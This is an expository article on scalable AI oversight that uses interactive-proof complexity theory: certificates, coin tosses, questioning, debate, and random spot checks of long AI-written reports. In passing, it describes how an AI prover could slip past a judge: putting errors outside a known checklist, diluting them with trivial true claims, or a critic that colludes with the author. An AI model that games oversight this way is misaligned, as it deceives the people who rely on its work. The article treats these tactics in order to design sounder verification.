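# Randomness and questioning by the judge in AI oversight, seen through Merlin–Arthur proofs

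## Certificates, coins and questions: the background

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. For example, an AI writes a 300-page report on the safety of a dam, a second AI writes one critique of it, and an engineer has one afternoon to decide whether to trust the report. The engineer cannot redo the analysis, but can read the critique, look up the passages it cites, and perhaps read a few random pages of the report or question the AI that wrote it.

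Computer scientists have studied this kind of situation since the 1980s in computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In their model, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim, and the verifier, who has limited time, decides whether to accept it. The prover is often called Merlin and the verifier Arthur. Babai and Moran (1988) picture a king who recognises his magician's supernatural intellect but does not trust him. In AI oversight, the prover is the AI, and the verifier is a human judge or a program acting for one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also allows the verifier to be a weaker AI.

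A method of proof has to meet two conditions. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover follows the rules. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with only small probability, whatever the prover does. Because soundness covers every possible strategy, including those nobody has thought of, the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover. As Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), it only needs to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

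### A critique as a certificate

The simplest method of proof is a certificate, a single fixed message that the verifier checks without asking questions. Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates it with a fable. King Arthur wants to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that no neighbours will fight, and he has a chart of the pairs who will sit together in peace. There are more than 10^250 arrangements, far too many to search. But if Merlin gives him a seating plan, Arthur only has to look up 150 pairs of neighbours in the chart to check it.

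A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some certificate w, of length polynomial in the length of x, makes V(x, w) = 1. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and complexity theorists use this as a stand-in for "feasible". The class P, which is contained in NP, consists of the problems that the verifier can solve in polynomial time without a certificate.

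If no peaceful seating exists, Merlin may know it, but a list of all the failed arrangements would be too long to present, and nobody has found a short certificate that would do instead. Complexity theorists conjecture that no system of short certificates covers every such chart (the conjecture is known as NP ≠ coNP). Some impossibilities do have short proofs. Earlier in the fable, Arthur wants to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies with mutual interest on both sides, and Merlin shows that this is impossible by naming 79 knights who have only 78 possible matches between them. That argument rests on a theorem about matchings, which has no known counterpart for seating plans. The definition of NP does not require the prover to prove that the answer is no.

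The claim that the dam report contains a serious flaw is like the claim that a seating plan exists, because one example can prove it. Suppose a critique points out that the water load on page 41 is half the figure in a table on page 212. The engineer can compare the two pages, and if the numbers conflict and the difference matters, the flaw is real, regardless of who wrote the critique or why. The claim that the report contains no serious flaw is like the claim that no seating plan exists. It covers every critique that anyone could write, so neither one critique nor a note from the second AI that it found nothing can establish it.

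Suppose the engineer nevertheless accepts any report that draws no valid critique. This rule is complete, because a report without flaws will pass. But it has practically no soundness, because a critic that is too weak, makes no effort or colludes with the author will let every flawed report through. A missing critique is evidence only to the extent that the engineer knows how likely this critic was to find a flaw if there was one.

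*ProofCouncil* (2026) contains a real instance. The system is an AI agent for open mathematical problems, and it includes a critic that examines draft proofs. On one problem the critic accepted a wrong proof, which human referees later rejected because it relied on a technical assertion that the cited references do not prove. The developers then showed the proof to another model, GPT-5.5-Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It described the gap as substantial only after it was shown a human solution. On a second problem, a critic that kept its memory of earlier exchanges accepted incomplete drafts at seven iterations, while a critic without that memory rejected all of them. The critic also made the opposite error, rejecting every version of a solution that the referees considered correct up to minor revisions. These are a few cases from one run,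 and the critic helped to keep wrong solutions out on almost all problems, but its verdict did not distinguish the wrong proof it accepted from the right ones.

One response is to build the limitation into the definition of a good answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines an answer as "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics, facing a given verifier with a given budget, produces no valid critique of it. The label therefore records only that those critics failed, and a stronger critic or a more capable verifier might still expose an error.

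A low rate of successful critiques also cannot show that a model's answers are good. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early study of models critiquing their own answers, compares the task with P and NP because recognising an error should be easier than avoiding it. Human labellers found nothing to criticise in less than 15% of the worst models' outputs, compared with over 30% of the best models' outputs. Either better answers or subtler flaws could explain the difference.

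### Coins and questions

Two papers at the same 1985 symposium broadened the idea of a proof. László Babai introduced Arthur–Merlin games to extend NP slightly, so that it would include certain problems about matrix groups. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff independently proposed interactive proofs to capture as many efficiently checkable claims as possible. They wrote that NP deals with proofs that can be "written down in a book", and they wanted to include those that can be "explained in class". Students in class can ask about the difficult step, so the teacher doesn't have to answer every possible question in advance, as someone writing a book does.

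A verifier who relies on random tests accepts a small chance of error. Babai and Moran give the example of testing whether a 300-digit number N is prime. A randomised test looks for a witness that N is composite, meaning a product of smaller numbers. If N is composite, each run finds a witness with probability above one half. The chance that a composite number would pass 1,000 independent runs is therefore below 2^−1000, so if none of them finds a witness, it is safe to call N prime. Finding no witness counts as evidence here, unlike the silence of the engineer's critic, because the verifier draws the tests at random and knows a lower bound on the chance that each one succeeds. Babai and Moran insist that the verifier must toss the coins. A prover who chose the tests could pick the ones that find nothing.

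The classes MA and AM take their names from the order in which Merlin and Arthur move. In MA, Merlin sends a certificate c, and Arthur then tosses coins, with result r, and runs a check V(x, c, r). The University of Waterloo's *Randomized Verification* lecture notes state the conditions as follows:

- If x is true, there is a certificate c that Arthur accepts with probability at least 2/3 over r.
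- If x is false, Arthur accepts each possible c with probability at most 1/3 over r.

In AM, Arthur tosses the coins first and sends the results to Merlin, who then chooses c. This reverses the order of the two steps in the definition:

- If x is true, then with probability at least 2/3 over r there is some c that Arthur accepts.
- If x is false, then with probability at most 1/3 over r there is some c that Arthur accepts.

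In MA, Merlin's certificate must pass most of the checks that Arthur might make, while in AM, Merlin can tailor his answer to the coins that came up. The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are conventional, since Arthur can make both kinds of error very rare by repeating the procedure and taking a majority vote. IP allows a polynomial number of messages back and forth, and Arthur's later questions may depend on Merlin's earlier answers.

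| Class | Who moves when | Arthur's coins | Rough counterpart in oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | Merlin sends a certificate, Arthur checks it | None | One written critique |
| MA | Merlin sends a certificate, Arthur tosses coins and checks it | Tossed after the certificate arrives | Random checks on a finished report |
| AM | Arthur sends coin tosses, Merlin answers once, Arthur checks the answer | Public | One random question and one answer |
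| IP | Arthur and Merlin alternate over many rounds | May stay private | A long interview |

The counterparts correspond only loosely. For instance, Arthur in MA has time to read the whole certificate, but the engineer who opens a 300-page report at random does not have time to read the whole report.

MA proofs have the practical advantage of being what Babai calls "publishable". Merlin can write the certificate down and leave, and any later reader can check it with fresh coin tosses. In AM, Merlin's answer fits one particular set of coin tosses, so later readers have to trust that those tosses were random. Babai and Moran suggest that humanity could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and keep Merlin's reply to it for posterity.

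Coins are public if Merlin can see the results once Arthur has tossed them, and private if Arthur can keep them hidden. In Babai's games all coins are public, and Arthur's messages consist only of the results. In the interactive proof systems of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, Arthur may choose a random string R in secret and send Merlin only a value f(R) computed from it. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of their paper, they consider both definitions useful because protocols are easier to design with private coins and general results are easier to prove with public ones. By then Goldwasser and Michael Sipser had shown that the two systems can prove the same claims.

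Privacy is separate from timing. Merlin writes an MA certificate before Arthur tosses his coins, so he cannot see them. An engineer who picks pages to check only after the report is finished relies on the same timing. Privacy matters when the engineer asks the AI to explain a page without revealing which figure on it is under test.

### Human judgement as an oracle

In these definitions the verifier's check is a program, which can do things like compare two numbers. But nobody has a program that decides whether a contract clause is fair or whether a certain risk to a valley is acceptable, because these questions depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model such judgement as an oracle, a black box that a computation can query but not inspect. The oracle is a function O that takes a string of fixed length and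 returns 0 or 1 in a single step. The program around it represents instructions in natural language, and the oracle represents human judgement together with other outside feedback, such as search results or sensor readings. In a second version, each answer is an independent random draw, to allow for the fuzziness of human opinion.

The motivating case is an AI that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and having experts read a whole document for one training example is too expensive. The aim is therefore to limit the verifier's queries to the oracle, since each one takes up a person's time. The prover can also query the oracle, but its queries don't take up a person's time because they stand for the AI's own predictions of what a person would say. With an oracle added, NP covers the problems where a person could confirm a proposed solution through a polynomial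 number of separate judgements. The solution might be a plan with a long argument that it will work. MA extends to include an oracle in the same way.

An oracle also restricts which theorems apply. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with a precise mathematical description, which human judgement lacks. A theorem relativises if it stays true whatever oracle all the parties share, and some famous theorems do not.

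An oracle's answers define what is correct, so a human in that role cannot be wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the human the verifier instead. The claim is then true or false before the human judges it, and the human can misread a table or lose track of an argument. The engineer with the dam report has both roles. Comparing page 41 with page 212 is verification, which the engineer can get wrong, while deciding how much risk is acceptable is closer to an oracle's answer.

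### The analogy with AI oversight

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied this way of thinking to AI training in *AI safety via debate*. They proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. To compare methods of supervision with a ladder of complexity classes, they replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H.

At the lowest level, the judge answers a question q unaided, as H(q), which gives the class P. At the next level, an AI makes one statement x and the judge assesses it. This covers the questions for which some x makes H(q, x) = 1, which is the class NP. At the third level, a second AI replies with a statement y, trying to make the judge say no, and the first AI wins if it has an x for which the judge says yes whatever y is. Each further reply adds a level, and debates of polynomial length reach PSPACE, the class of problems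 solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The upper rungs are there because a critique can itself be flawed, and a judge may be unable to assess it. In an example from the paper, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have ruled Bali out for a bad reason.

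The dam report and its critique correspond to x and y. On this ladder a critic's silence is informative, because the theory assumes that the critic plays as well as possible, so if its best objection fails, all the others do too. The engineer then has to trust that the critic can find the flaw and has a reason to report it. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this is true in any given setting is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues doubt both this claim and the assumption that the two AIs have equal abilities, and they look for protocols with one prover.

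The judge in the ladder tosses no coins and follows a fixed rule, and each new rung adds one more statement by an opponent. Babai's games and interactive proofs instead keep a single prover and strengthen the verifier with random choices and questions. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" because they do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every problem in PSPACE. They leave the question of how well people judge debates to experiments.

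## What randomness and questioning add, separately and together

Interactive proofs usually combine questions with coin tosses, so we cannot tell from their success alone which of the two is responsible. One way to find out is to remove each in turn.

### Questions without coins

Suppose the engineer interviews the AI about the dam report but picks every question by a fixed rule, based only on the report and the answers so far. An AI given the rule can work out each question in turn, choose its answer, and hand over a complete transcript instead of being interviewed. The engineer then only has to check that the rule produces each question in the transcript and that the interview ends in acceptance.

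A verifier without coins accepts only NP problems, however many rounds of questions it asks. If the claim is true, an honest prover can win the interview, so a winning transcript exists. No such transcript exists for a false claim, because a prover could recite its answers and win every time, which soundness rules out. The transcript has polynomial length because the verifier runs in polynomial time, so it is an NP certificate. It also contains only what would come up in the interview, so asking questions by a known rule doesn't let the verifier read less than it would with the best certificate.

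The argument still works when the verifier consults human judgement through an oracle with fixed answers, because the prover can query the same oracle. It fails if each human answer is instead an independent random draw, because the variation in answers gives the verifier a source of randomness, and its questions can then depend on draws that the prover could not foresee.

A real engineer does not follow a rule that the AI knows, so an unexpected question may catch the AI unprepared. But nobody can quantify that protection, and it shrinks as AIs get better at predicting people. A verifier who tosses coins knows the odds of surprising the prover, no matter how well it predicts people.

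### Coins without questions

The University of Waterloo lecture notes give an example of an MA proof about arithmetic circuits, which are recipes for computing a polynomial by additions and multiplications. Merlin claims that a given circuit is longer than necessary, and his certificate is a shorter circuit for the same polynomial. Arthur can easily compare the lengths, but confirming that the two circuits compute the same polynomial is harder, because writing out all the terms could take exponential time.

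So Arthur puts the same random numbers into both circuits and compares the results. If he draws each number from a set of s values, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma says that two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/s of the inputs. With degree 50 and numbers between 1 and 10,000, a wrong certificate passes one test with probability at most 1/200, and two independent tests with probability at most 1/40,000. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for making this comparison without randomness, even with the help of a certificate. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026) still has to assume that certificates which make this possible exist.

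If Merlin saw Arthur's random numbers before sending his circuit, he could look for a wrong circuit that happens to give the right result for those numbers. MA is still contained in AM, where Merlin does see Arthur's random coins first, because Arthur can make up for this disadvantage by running more checks.

Suppose that certificates are m bits long, so that there are 2^m of them. If the claim is false, each certificate passes for at most a third of Arthur's possible coin sequences. However, different certificates may pass for different sequences, and together they may cover all of them. In that case Merlin, having seen the coins, would always find a certificate that works. To prevent this, Arthur repeats his check and takes a majority vote until any one certificate passes with probability at most (1/3) · 2^−m. The chance that the coins leave Merlin even one usable certificate is then at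 most the sum of these probabilities over all certificates:

2^m · (1/3) · 2^−m = 1/3

This step, called a union bound, gives the soundness that AM requires. Completeness is unaffected, because if the claim is true, Merlin can ignore the coins and send the certificate he would have sent anyway.

The number of repetitions can be very large. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, bounds the error of a majority vote over N independent runs by e^(−N/18). By that bound, a 10-bit certificate needs 145 runs, and a one-page certificate of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, needs about 300,000. Both numbers are polynomial, but an engineer who lets the AI see the checks before it writes could not carry out 300,000 runs. Lu also warns that repeated calls to an AI judge may not be independent. If the judge misreads a passage the same way each time, repeating the run will not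 correct the verdict.

Converting an MA proof into an AM proof also takes more coins. Vereshchagin (2026), in *How Much Randomness is Needed to Convert MA Protocols to AM Protocols?*, notes that an MA proof with an *m*-bit certificate and *a* coins can become an AM proof with *a* + O(*m*) coins. He then shows that for some oracles the number cannot fall below *m* + *a*, apart from a small logarithmic term. With those oracles, a verifier who reveals the coins first must toss more of them when certificates get longer.

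### A few questions and many questions

Once Arthur can use both randomness and questions, adding a fixed number of rounds does not let him and Merlin settle more problems. Let AM[k] be the class of problems they can settle with k messages, Arthur sending the first. Babai proved that AM[k] equals AM for every constant k of at least 2. Suppose they speak in the order Arthur, Merlin, Arthur, Merlin. A version of the union-bound argument lets the middle two messages swap places, so Arthur can send all his coins at once and Merlin can then give both his answers together. Each swap makes the messages longer by a polynomial factor. Their length stays polynomial after a fixed number of swaps, but may not if the number of swaps grows with the input, so the argument does not extend to conversations whose number of messages grows with the input.

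In this theory, then, ten random questions can establish nothing that one could not, though the single exchange may be far longer.

The claim that no seating plan exists for King Arthur's knights is a coNP claim, meaning that a single counterexample would refute it. So is the claim that the dam report has no flaw. Some coNP claims have AM proofs, which use one random question, such as the claim that two networks differ in structure however their nodes are relabeled. But Boppana, Håstad and Zachos showed in 1987 that if all coNP claims had AM proofs, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy consists of the levels of the debate ladder that have a fixed number of statements.

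To see why, take a claim of the form "some statement x survives every possible reply y". Merlin could send x and then prove, by the supposed AM method, that no reply defeats it. The order would be Merlin, Arthur, Merlin, which shortens to AM. Every AM problem can also be stated in the reverse form, "for every y there is some x", so each claim that begins with "some" could be rewritten to begin with "every". Repeating this rewriting would shorten any longer chain to two steps, so adding further statements to a debate of fixed length would gain nothing. Most complexity theorists think the levels are different, and therefore that a fixed number of random questions cannot in general certify the absence of a flaw.

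Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found that interactive proofs with a polynomial number of rounds can prove all true coNP claims, including every true claim that no seating plan exists. In 1990 Shamir extended their method to show that IP = PSPACE. IP cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can go through all possible conversations one at a time and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing Arthur. The surprising part was that IP contains all of PSPACE, which includes the whole polynomial hierarchy.

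This means that oversight of a claim about all possible critiques need not depend on one critic failing to object. If a program could recognise a valid critique of the dam report, a sufficiently powerful AI could convince the engineer, by answering random questions, that the program would reject every critique up to a given length. Debate between two AIs also reaches PSPACE, with a judge who uses no randomness, so randomness and questioning together can replace the opposing AI.

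The theorem may require Merlin to perform calculations as hard as counting all the valid critiques. The sum-check protocol behind its proof also needs the program as an explicit formula, and it fails when the program has to call an oracle such as human judgement.

### Whether coins really add power

The classes MA and AM contain NP, but it does not follow that they are larger. Most experts expect all three to be equal.

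Derandomisation replaces random coins with strings that a program computes. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that no small circuit can distinguish from real coin tosses. If the seed's length is only a constant times log n, there are polynomially many seeds, so Arthur can do without coins by running his check once with the string from each seed and taking the majority verdict.

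Knowing all the generator's strings in advance does not help Merlin. For every certificate he could send, Arthur's check with that certificate built in is a small circuit, so it accepts about as often on the generator's strings as on real coins. If some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, then such generators exist, as Impagliazzo and Wigderson showed in 1997, and MA = NP.

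AM needs a stronger assumption because the generator must also work for a check that includes Merlin's choice of answer. Klivans and van Melkebeek proved that AM = NP if certain problems are hard even for circuits that can call a solver for NP problems. Miltersen and Vinodchandran weakened the assumption using hitting sets. *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012) describes a hitting set for AM as a polynomial-size collection of strings that can replace Arthur's random message. If a claim is false, Merlin has no acceptable answer to at least one string in the collection. He can therefore write out his answers to all the strings in advance, and the list is an ordinary NP certificate.

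Nobody has proved the hardness assumptions or that coins add power. As Vereshchagin explains, if P equalled NP, MA would equal P, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P. A proof that MA is larger than NP would therefore also prove P ≠ NP and settle a famous open problem. The same reasoning applies to AM.

AI systems proved many theorems in complexity theory in 2026, but none has decided whether MA or AM equals NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that there are still no good approaches to P versus NP. The closest positive result came in October, when an OpenAI model proved that randomness gives no extra power to programs whose memory is only logarithmic in the length of the input, as Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). This fits the expectation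 that randomness is dispensable, but it does not cover MA or AM, and the list of theoretical results in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) has no entry for either class.

In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This ruled out one possible way to certify in a single message that there are no flaws. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products of its entries, and computing it is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. If small arithmetic circuits for the permanent existed, Merlin could send them, and Arthur could use coins to check their values for larger matrices against those for smaller ones. He could then count the seating plans himself and see whether there are any. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* credits this argument to Kabanets and Impagliazzo. But as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026),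 the permanent needs circuits larger than any polynomial, so Merlin cannot send them in a certificate of polynomial length. Fortnow adds that the theorem does not separate the ordinary classes, because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones.

Another result of October 2026 gives some reason for caution about hardness assumptions. OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm for the logical puzzle 3-SAT, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm refutes the exponential-time hypothesis, which states that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Researchers had derived many lower bounds from this hypothesis since 1999. Derandomisation of MA and AM rests on different assumptions, which the algorithm does not refute.

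The expected gain therefore comes from combining randomness with many questions. Without randomness, the judge can verify only claims in NP, even with many questions. With randomness but no questions, or a fixed number of them, the judge is probably still limited to NP. With both randomness and many questions, the judge can verify any claim in PSPACE, which almost everyone believes is larger than NP, although that is also unproved.

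### Gains that do not depend on unproved assumptions

Derandomisation adds work that complexity classes do not reflect. An Arthur with real coins can run one check, but an Arthur with a generator has to run one for every seed, which means more than a million checks for a 20-bit seed. The extra checks do not matter in a theory that ignores polynomial factors, but an engineer with one afternoon needs a measure that counts how much they must read and how many people they must ask. Theorists have proved that coins help on that measure.

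Vereshchagin constructed an oracle relative to which MA and NP differ. The oracle is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each certificate and a column for each possible outcome of Arthur's coin flips. Either some row has more than two-thirds ones, or every row has less than one-third ones. Merlin names a row, and Arthur looks at a random entry in it.

In the dam example, the rows could be warning plans for the valley, and the columns a million residents who each approve or reject a plan. Suppose that either some plan has the approval of more than two-thirds of them or every plan has the approval of fewer than a third. The AI names a plan. The engineer asks 101 residents at random and takes the majority answer, and by Lu's bound the chance of error is below 0.4%. An engineer who picks residents by a fixed rule and wants certainty needs more than 333,000 approvals, because with fewer,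 the residents who approved might be the only ones who do. The oracle is artificial, and nothing shows that human judgement in general resembles it. But when a claim is about the share of people who would agree, random sampling needs far fewer questions.

Set disjointness is the standard example of a saving in reading. Suppose Alice has the list of part numbers installed in the dam and Bob has the list of recalled part numbers, both from a catalogue of n = 1,000,000. They want to know whether the lists have no number in common. Together they play the role of Arthur, and Merlin knows both lists. The measure is the total number of bits that all three send, which doesn't count Alice and Bob reading their own lists.

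Merlin can certify an overlap with 20 bits by naming one shared part number, which Alice and Bob then look up. Certifying that there is no overlap takes at least n bits if nobody tosses coins. Suppose Alice's list is a set S of part numbers and Bob's list is all the other numbers. There are 2^n such cases, one for each S, and the lists are disjoint in all of them. If two different sets S and S′ led to the same certificate and messages, Alice and Bob would also accept when Alice has S and Bob has the list that belongs to S′, and when Alice has S′ and Bob has the list that belongs to S. But the lists in at least one of these mixed pairs share a number, so accepting would be wrong. Each of the 2^n cases therefore needs its own combination of certificate and messages, which takes at least n bits.

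Randomness alone does not help much either. Klauck, in *Rectangle Size Bounds and Threshold Covers in Communication Complexity*, cites a theorem of Razborov that without Merlin the number of bits exchanged stays proportional to n. The exception is when the lists are short. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a protocol by Håstad and Wigderson that, if each list has only k entries, needs a number of bits proportional to k, however large the catalogue.

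A certificate together with coins brings the cost down to about the square root of n. Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, gave a protocol for a closely related problem, and *Equality, Revisited* (2015) notes that it covers disjointness as well. For a million part numbers it can work as follows:

1. Alice and Bob arrange the catalogue in a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. For each row, Alice finds the polynomial of degree at most 999 whose value at column i is 1 if she has that part and 0 if she does not. Bob does the same for his list. All calculations are modulo the prime 1,000,003, so each number takes 20 bits.
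2. Multiplying Alice's polynomial by Bob's in each row and adding up the rows gives a polynomial s of degree at most 1,998. Its value at column i is the number of shared parts in that column. Merlin sends the 1,999 coefficients of s, which takes 39,980 bits.
3. Alice checks that Merlin's polynomial is zero at all 1,000 columns.
4. Alice picks a random number r and sends it to Bob. Bob replies with the values of his 1,000 polynomials at r, which takes 20,000 bits. Alice uses them to calculate s(r) and compares it with the value of Merlin's polynomial at r.

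If the lists overlap, the true s is nonzero in at least one column, so Merlin has to send a different polynomial to pass step 3. Two different polynomials of degree 1,998 agree at no more than 1,998 points, so Merlin's polynomial passes step 4 with probability at most 1,998/1,000,003, or about 0.2%. The protocol uses 60,000 bits in total. Merlin must send his polynomial before he learns r, because otherwise he could send a false one that has the right value at r.

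| Method | Bits for n = 1,000,000 | As text, at 3,000 characters a page | Chance of accepting lists that overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate, no coins | At least 1,000,000 | 42 pages | None |
| Many questions, no coins | At least 1,000,000 | 42 pages | None |
| Certificate and coins | 60,000 | 2.5 pages | 0.2% |
| Twenty rounds with coins | About 1,600 | 200 characters | 0.004% |

Klauck proved a lower bound of order √n, so no cleverer certificate can improve much on the square root. The bound comes from the same counting as the proof that MA lies inside AM. A protocol that uses c bits has up to 2^c certificates, so Arthur needs about c repetitions to be safe against all of them, which takes about c² bits. Klauck showed that c² cannot fall below the order of n. The minimum number of bits is unknown when Arthur asks a random question and Merlin gives one answer. Watson (2026), in *Pseudodeterminism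 and MA != NP^BPP in Communication Complexity*, reports that nobody has proved a lower bound above the order of log n for any explicit problem in that setting.

In MA, if the claim is true, at least one certificate has to convince Arthur, but his coin flips may leave him undecided about others. Watson's own theorem shows that some problems can be checked efficiently with this freedom, but not if Arthur has to reach a clear verdict on every certificate.

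Alice and Bob can also shorten one message by lengthening another. In *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017), a parameter T sets the number of rows in the grid. With 100 rows instead of 1,000, Merlin's message grows to about 400,000 bits and Bob's shrinks to 2,000. *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2018) reduces both messages by a logarithmic factor. Making Merlin's message longer and Bob's shorter would suit a case where a program can read the AI's long certificate but messages between the human reviewers need to be short.

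If the reviewers cannot talk to each other, they save less communication. *Equality, Revisited* considers an Alice and a Bob who share no randomness and only report to a referee. The random choice must stay hidden from Merlin, and without communication it stays hidden from the other reviewer too. The protocol then needs on the order of n^(2/3) log n bits. For a million part numbers, n^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times the square root of n.

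More rounds reduce the communication much further. The sum-check protocol takes 20 rounds for a million part numbers, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. In each round Merlin sends three numbers and Alice replies with a random number, and at the end Bob sends one number. At 20 bits per number, the total is 1,620 bits. Without coins, the same 20 rounds would need at least a million bits, because Merlin could send all his answers in advance as a certificate.

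Proof-assisted streaming applies the same protocols to a verifier who sees the data only once and cannot store them. Before the data arrive, the verifier secretly picks a random point. As each item passes, the verifier updates a running value, which by the end equals the data's polynomial evaluated at that point. The verifier then questions the prover and compares the final answer with the stored value. The verifier needs to store only a few numbers, even for a very long stream.

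These savings are in what the parties send and remember. Alice, Bob and the streaming verifier still have to process every item of their data. A program can do this easily, so the model fits a human judge whose attention is limited but who can leave scanning lists and tables to software.

Random checks are less effective on prose. They work well on polynomials because a single false count changes the polynomial's value at almost every point. A written report isn't encoded this way, so one wrong figure in a 300-page report may leave the other 299 pages looking correct. An engineer who checks one page at random would then miss the error 299 times out of 300.

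## Random spot checks

One random page is a weak test for one wrong figure in a 300-page report. The odds improve if the report has more errors or the engineer checks more pages, and they are easy to calculate if the spot check meets three conditions:

- The work stays fixed, so the AI cannot revise anything once the checking starts.
- The judge has a complete list of the parts to check, and each part passes or fails by itself.
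- The judge draws from the list only after the work is finished, and every part has the same chance of coming up.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an AI that proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet. Ten sessions give 100 requirements. Ten are that each session's speakers and room are available. The other 90 come from the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement per pair that they don't need the same speaker at the same time and another that they don't need the same room. The organiser draws one requirement at random and checks the relevant entries against the original records. If the schedule breaks that requirement, it fails the check whatever the AI says. A schedule with a conflict therefore passes one draw with probability at most 99/100.

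A written report rarely comes with such a complete list. If the dam report never mentions earthquakes, no draw can expose the gap unless the engineer has put earthquakes on the list. Contradictions are also hard to list. The water load on page 41 may look reasonable until someone compares it with the table on page 212, so the list has to include pairs of claims. A report with 1,000 claims has 499,500 pairs. If only one pair is contradictory, 300 random draws have a 0.06% chance of finding it.

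An AI that decides how much to write can also dilute its errors. Ten false claims make up 1% of a report with 1,000 claims, but only 0.1% if the AI adds 9,000 trivial true ones. The engineer can respond by giving important claims a higher chance of being checked. The chance of catching a false claim then depends on how much weight the engineer gave it.

### The odds of missing every error

Suppose that k of the N parts are wrong. One draw misses them with probability 1 − k/N. If the judge returns each part to the list before drawing again, the draws are independent, and the chance that m draws all miss is

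(1 − k/N)^m

If a report has 1,000 claims and 10 are false, the chance that 300 random draws miss all ten is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Some of these draws will repeat a claim the engineer has already checked. With 300 different claims, the chance falls to 2.8%, and 258 are enough for 5%.

If only one of the 1,000 claims is false, checking m different claims at random finds it with probability m/1,000. The same 300 checks then find it only 30% of the time, and the engineer would have to check 950 claims to have a 95% chance of finding it.

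| False claims among 1,000 | Chance that 300 different draws find at least one | Different draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 950 |
| 3 | 66% | 631 |
| 10 | 97% | 258 |
| 30 | Over 99.9% | 94 |

The formula depends on the share of false claims, not the length of the report. If 1% of the claims are false, 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the report has a thousand claims or a million. Spot checks therefore work very well for measuring the overall quality of a large body of work. As a rule of thumb, if m random draws all pass, the share of false claims is unlikely to be above 3/m, because a report with a larger share would pass less than 5% of the time.

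Random draws can be a worse way to find a single fatal error than reading everything. In the schedule example, suppose one requirement out of 100 fails and the organiser gets nine checks in ten right. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser needs 332 passed checks to keep the risk of accepting the faulty schedule at 5%. An organiser who makes no mistakes could find the failure by checking all 100 requirements once.

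### Checklists and critiques

A fixed checklist of 300 claims works as well as 300 random draws if the author's errors don't depend on the list. But an author who knows the list can get those 300 claims right and make errors among the other 700, which are never checked. In training, this can happen without the AI intending it. If the same kinds of claim determine the reward every time, training improves only those kinds.

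If m different claims are drawn at random from N, each has an m/N chance of being checked, so the AI has no safe place for an error. No other way of choosing m claims can guarantee a higher chance. The chances for all N claims always add up to m, so at least one claim has a chance of m/N or less, and an AI that knew the chances would put the error there. The guarantee holds only if the AI can't predict the draw while it is writing.

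A critique works better for rare errors. A critic that reads the whole report may find the one false claim in a thousand and name the page, so the engineer makes one check instead of 950. If the critic finds such errors 80% of the time, it is far more useful than 300 random draws. But that rate depends on the critic's skill and honesty, which the engineer may not know. Random draws don't require a skilled or honest critic, but they are likely to find only common errors.

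The engineer can also use random draws to measure the critic. Suppose the critic submits a list of errors, and the engineer, without looking at it, checks 300 random claims and finds ten false ones. If the critic listed four of those ten, it has found roughly 40% of the errors the engineer can recognise. The engineer can use this figure to judge how far to trust claims the critic didn't list. But ten cases give only a rough estimate, and the method gives none when errors are too rare to appear in the sample.

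### Freivalds' test

When errors are rare, a judge can sometimes replace the list of parts with a list of questions that each depend on many parts. A single error may then make a large share of the answers wrong.

Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example in 1977. Suppose an AI multiplies two matrices A and B, which are square tables of numbers, and claims that the product is C. The judge picks a random column t of zeros and ones, calculates Bt and then A(Bt), and compares the result with Ct. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

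Here is an example with two rows and two columns. The rows are separated by semicolons:

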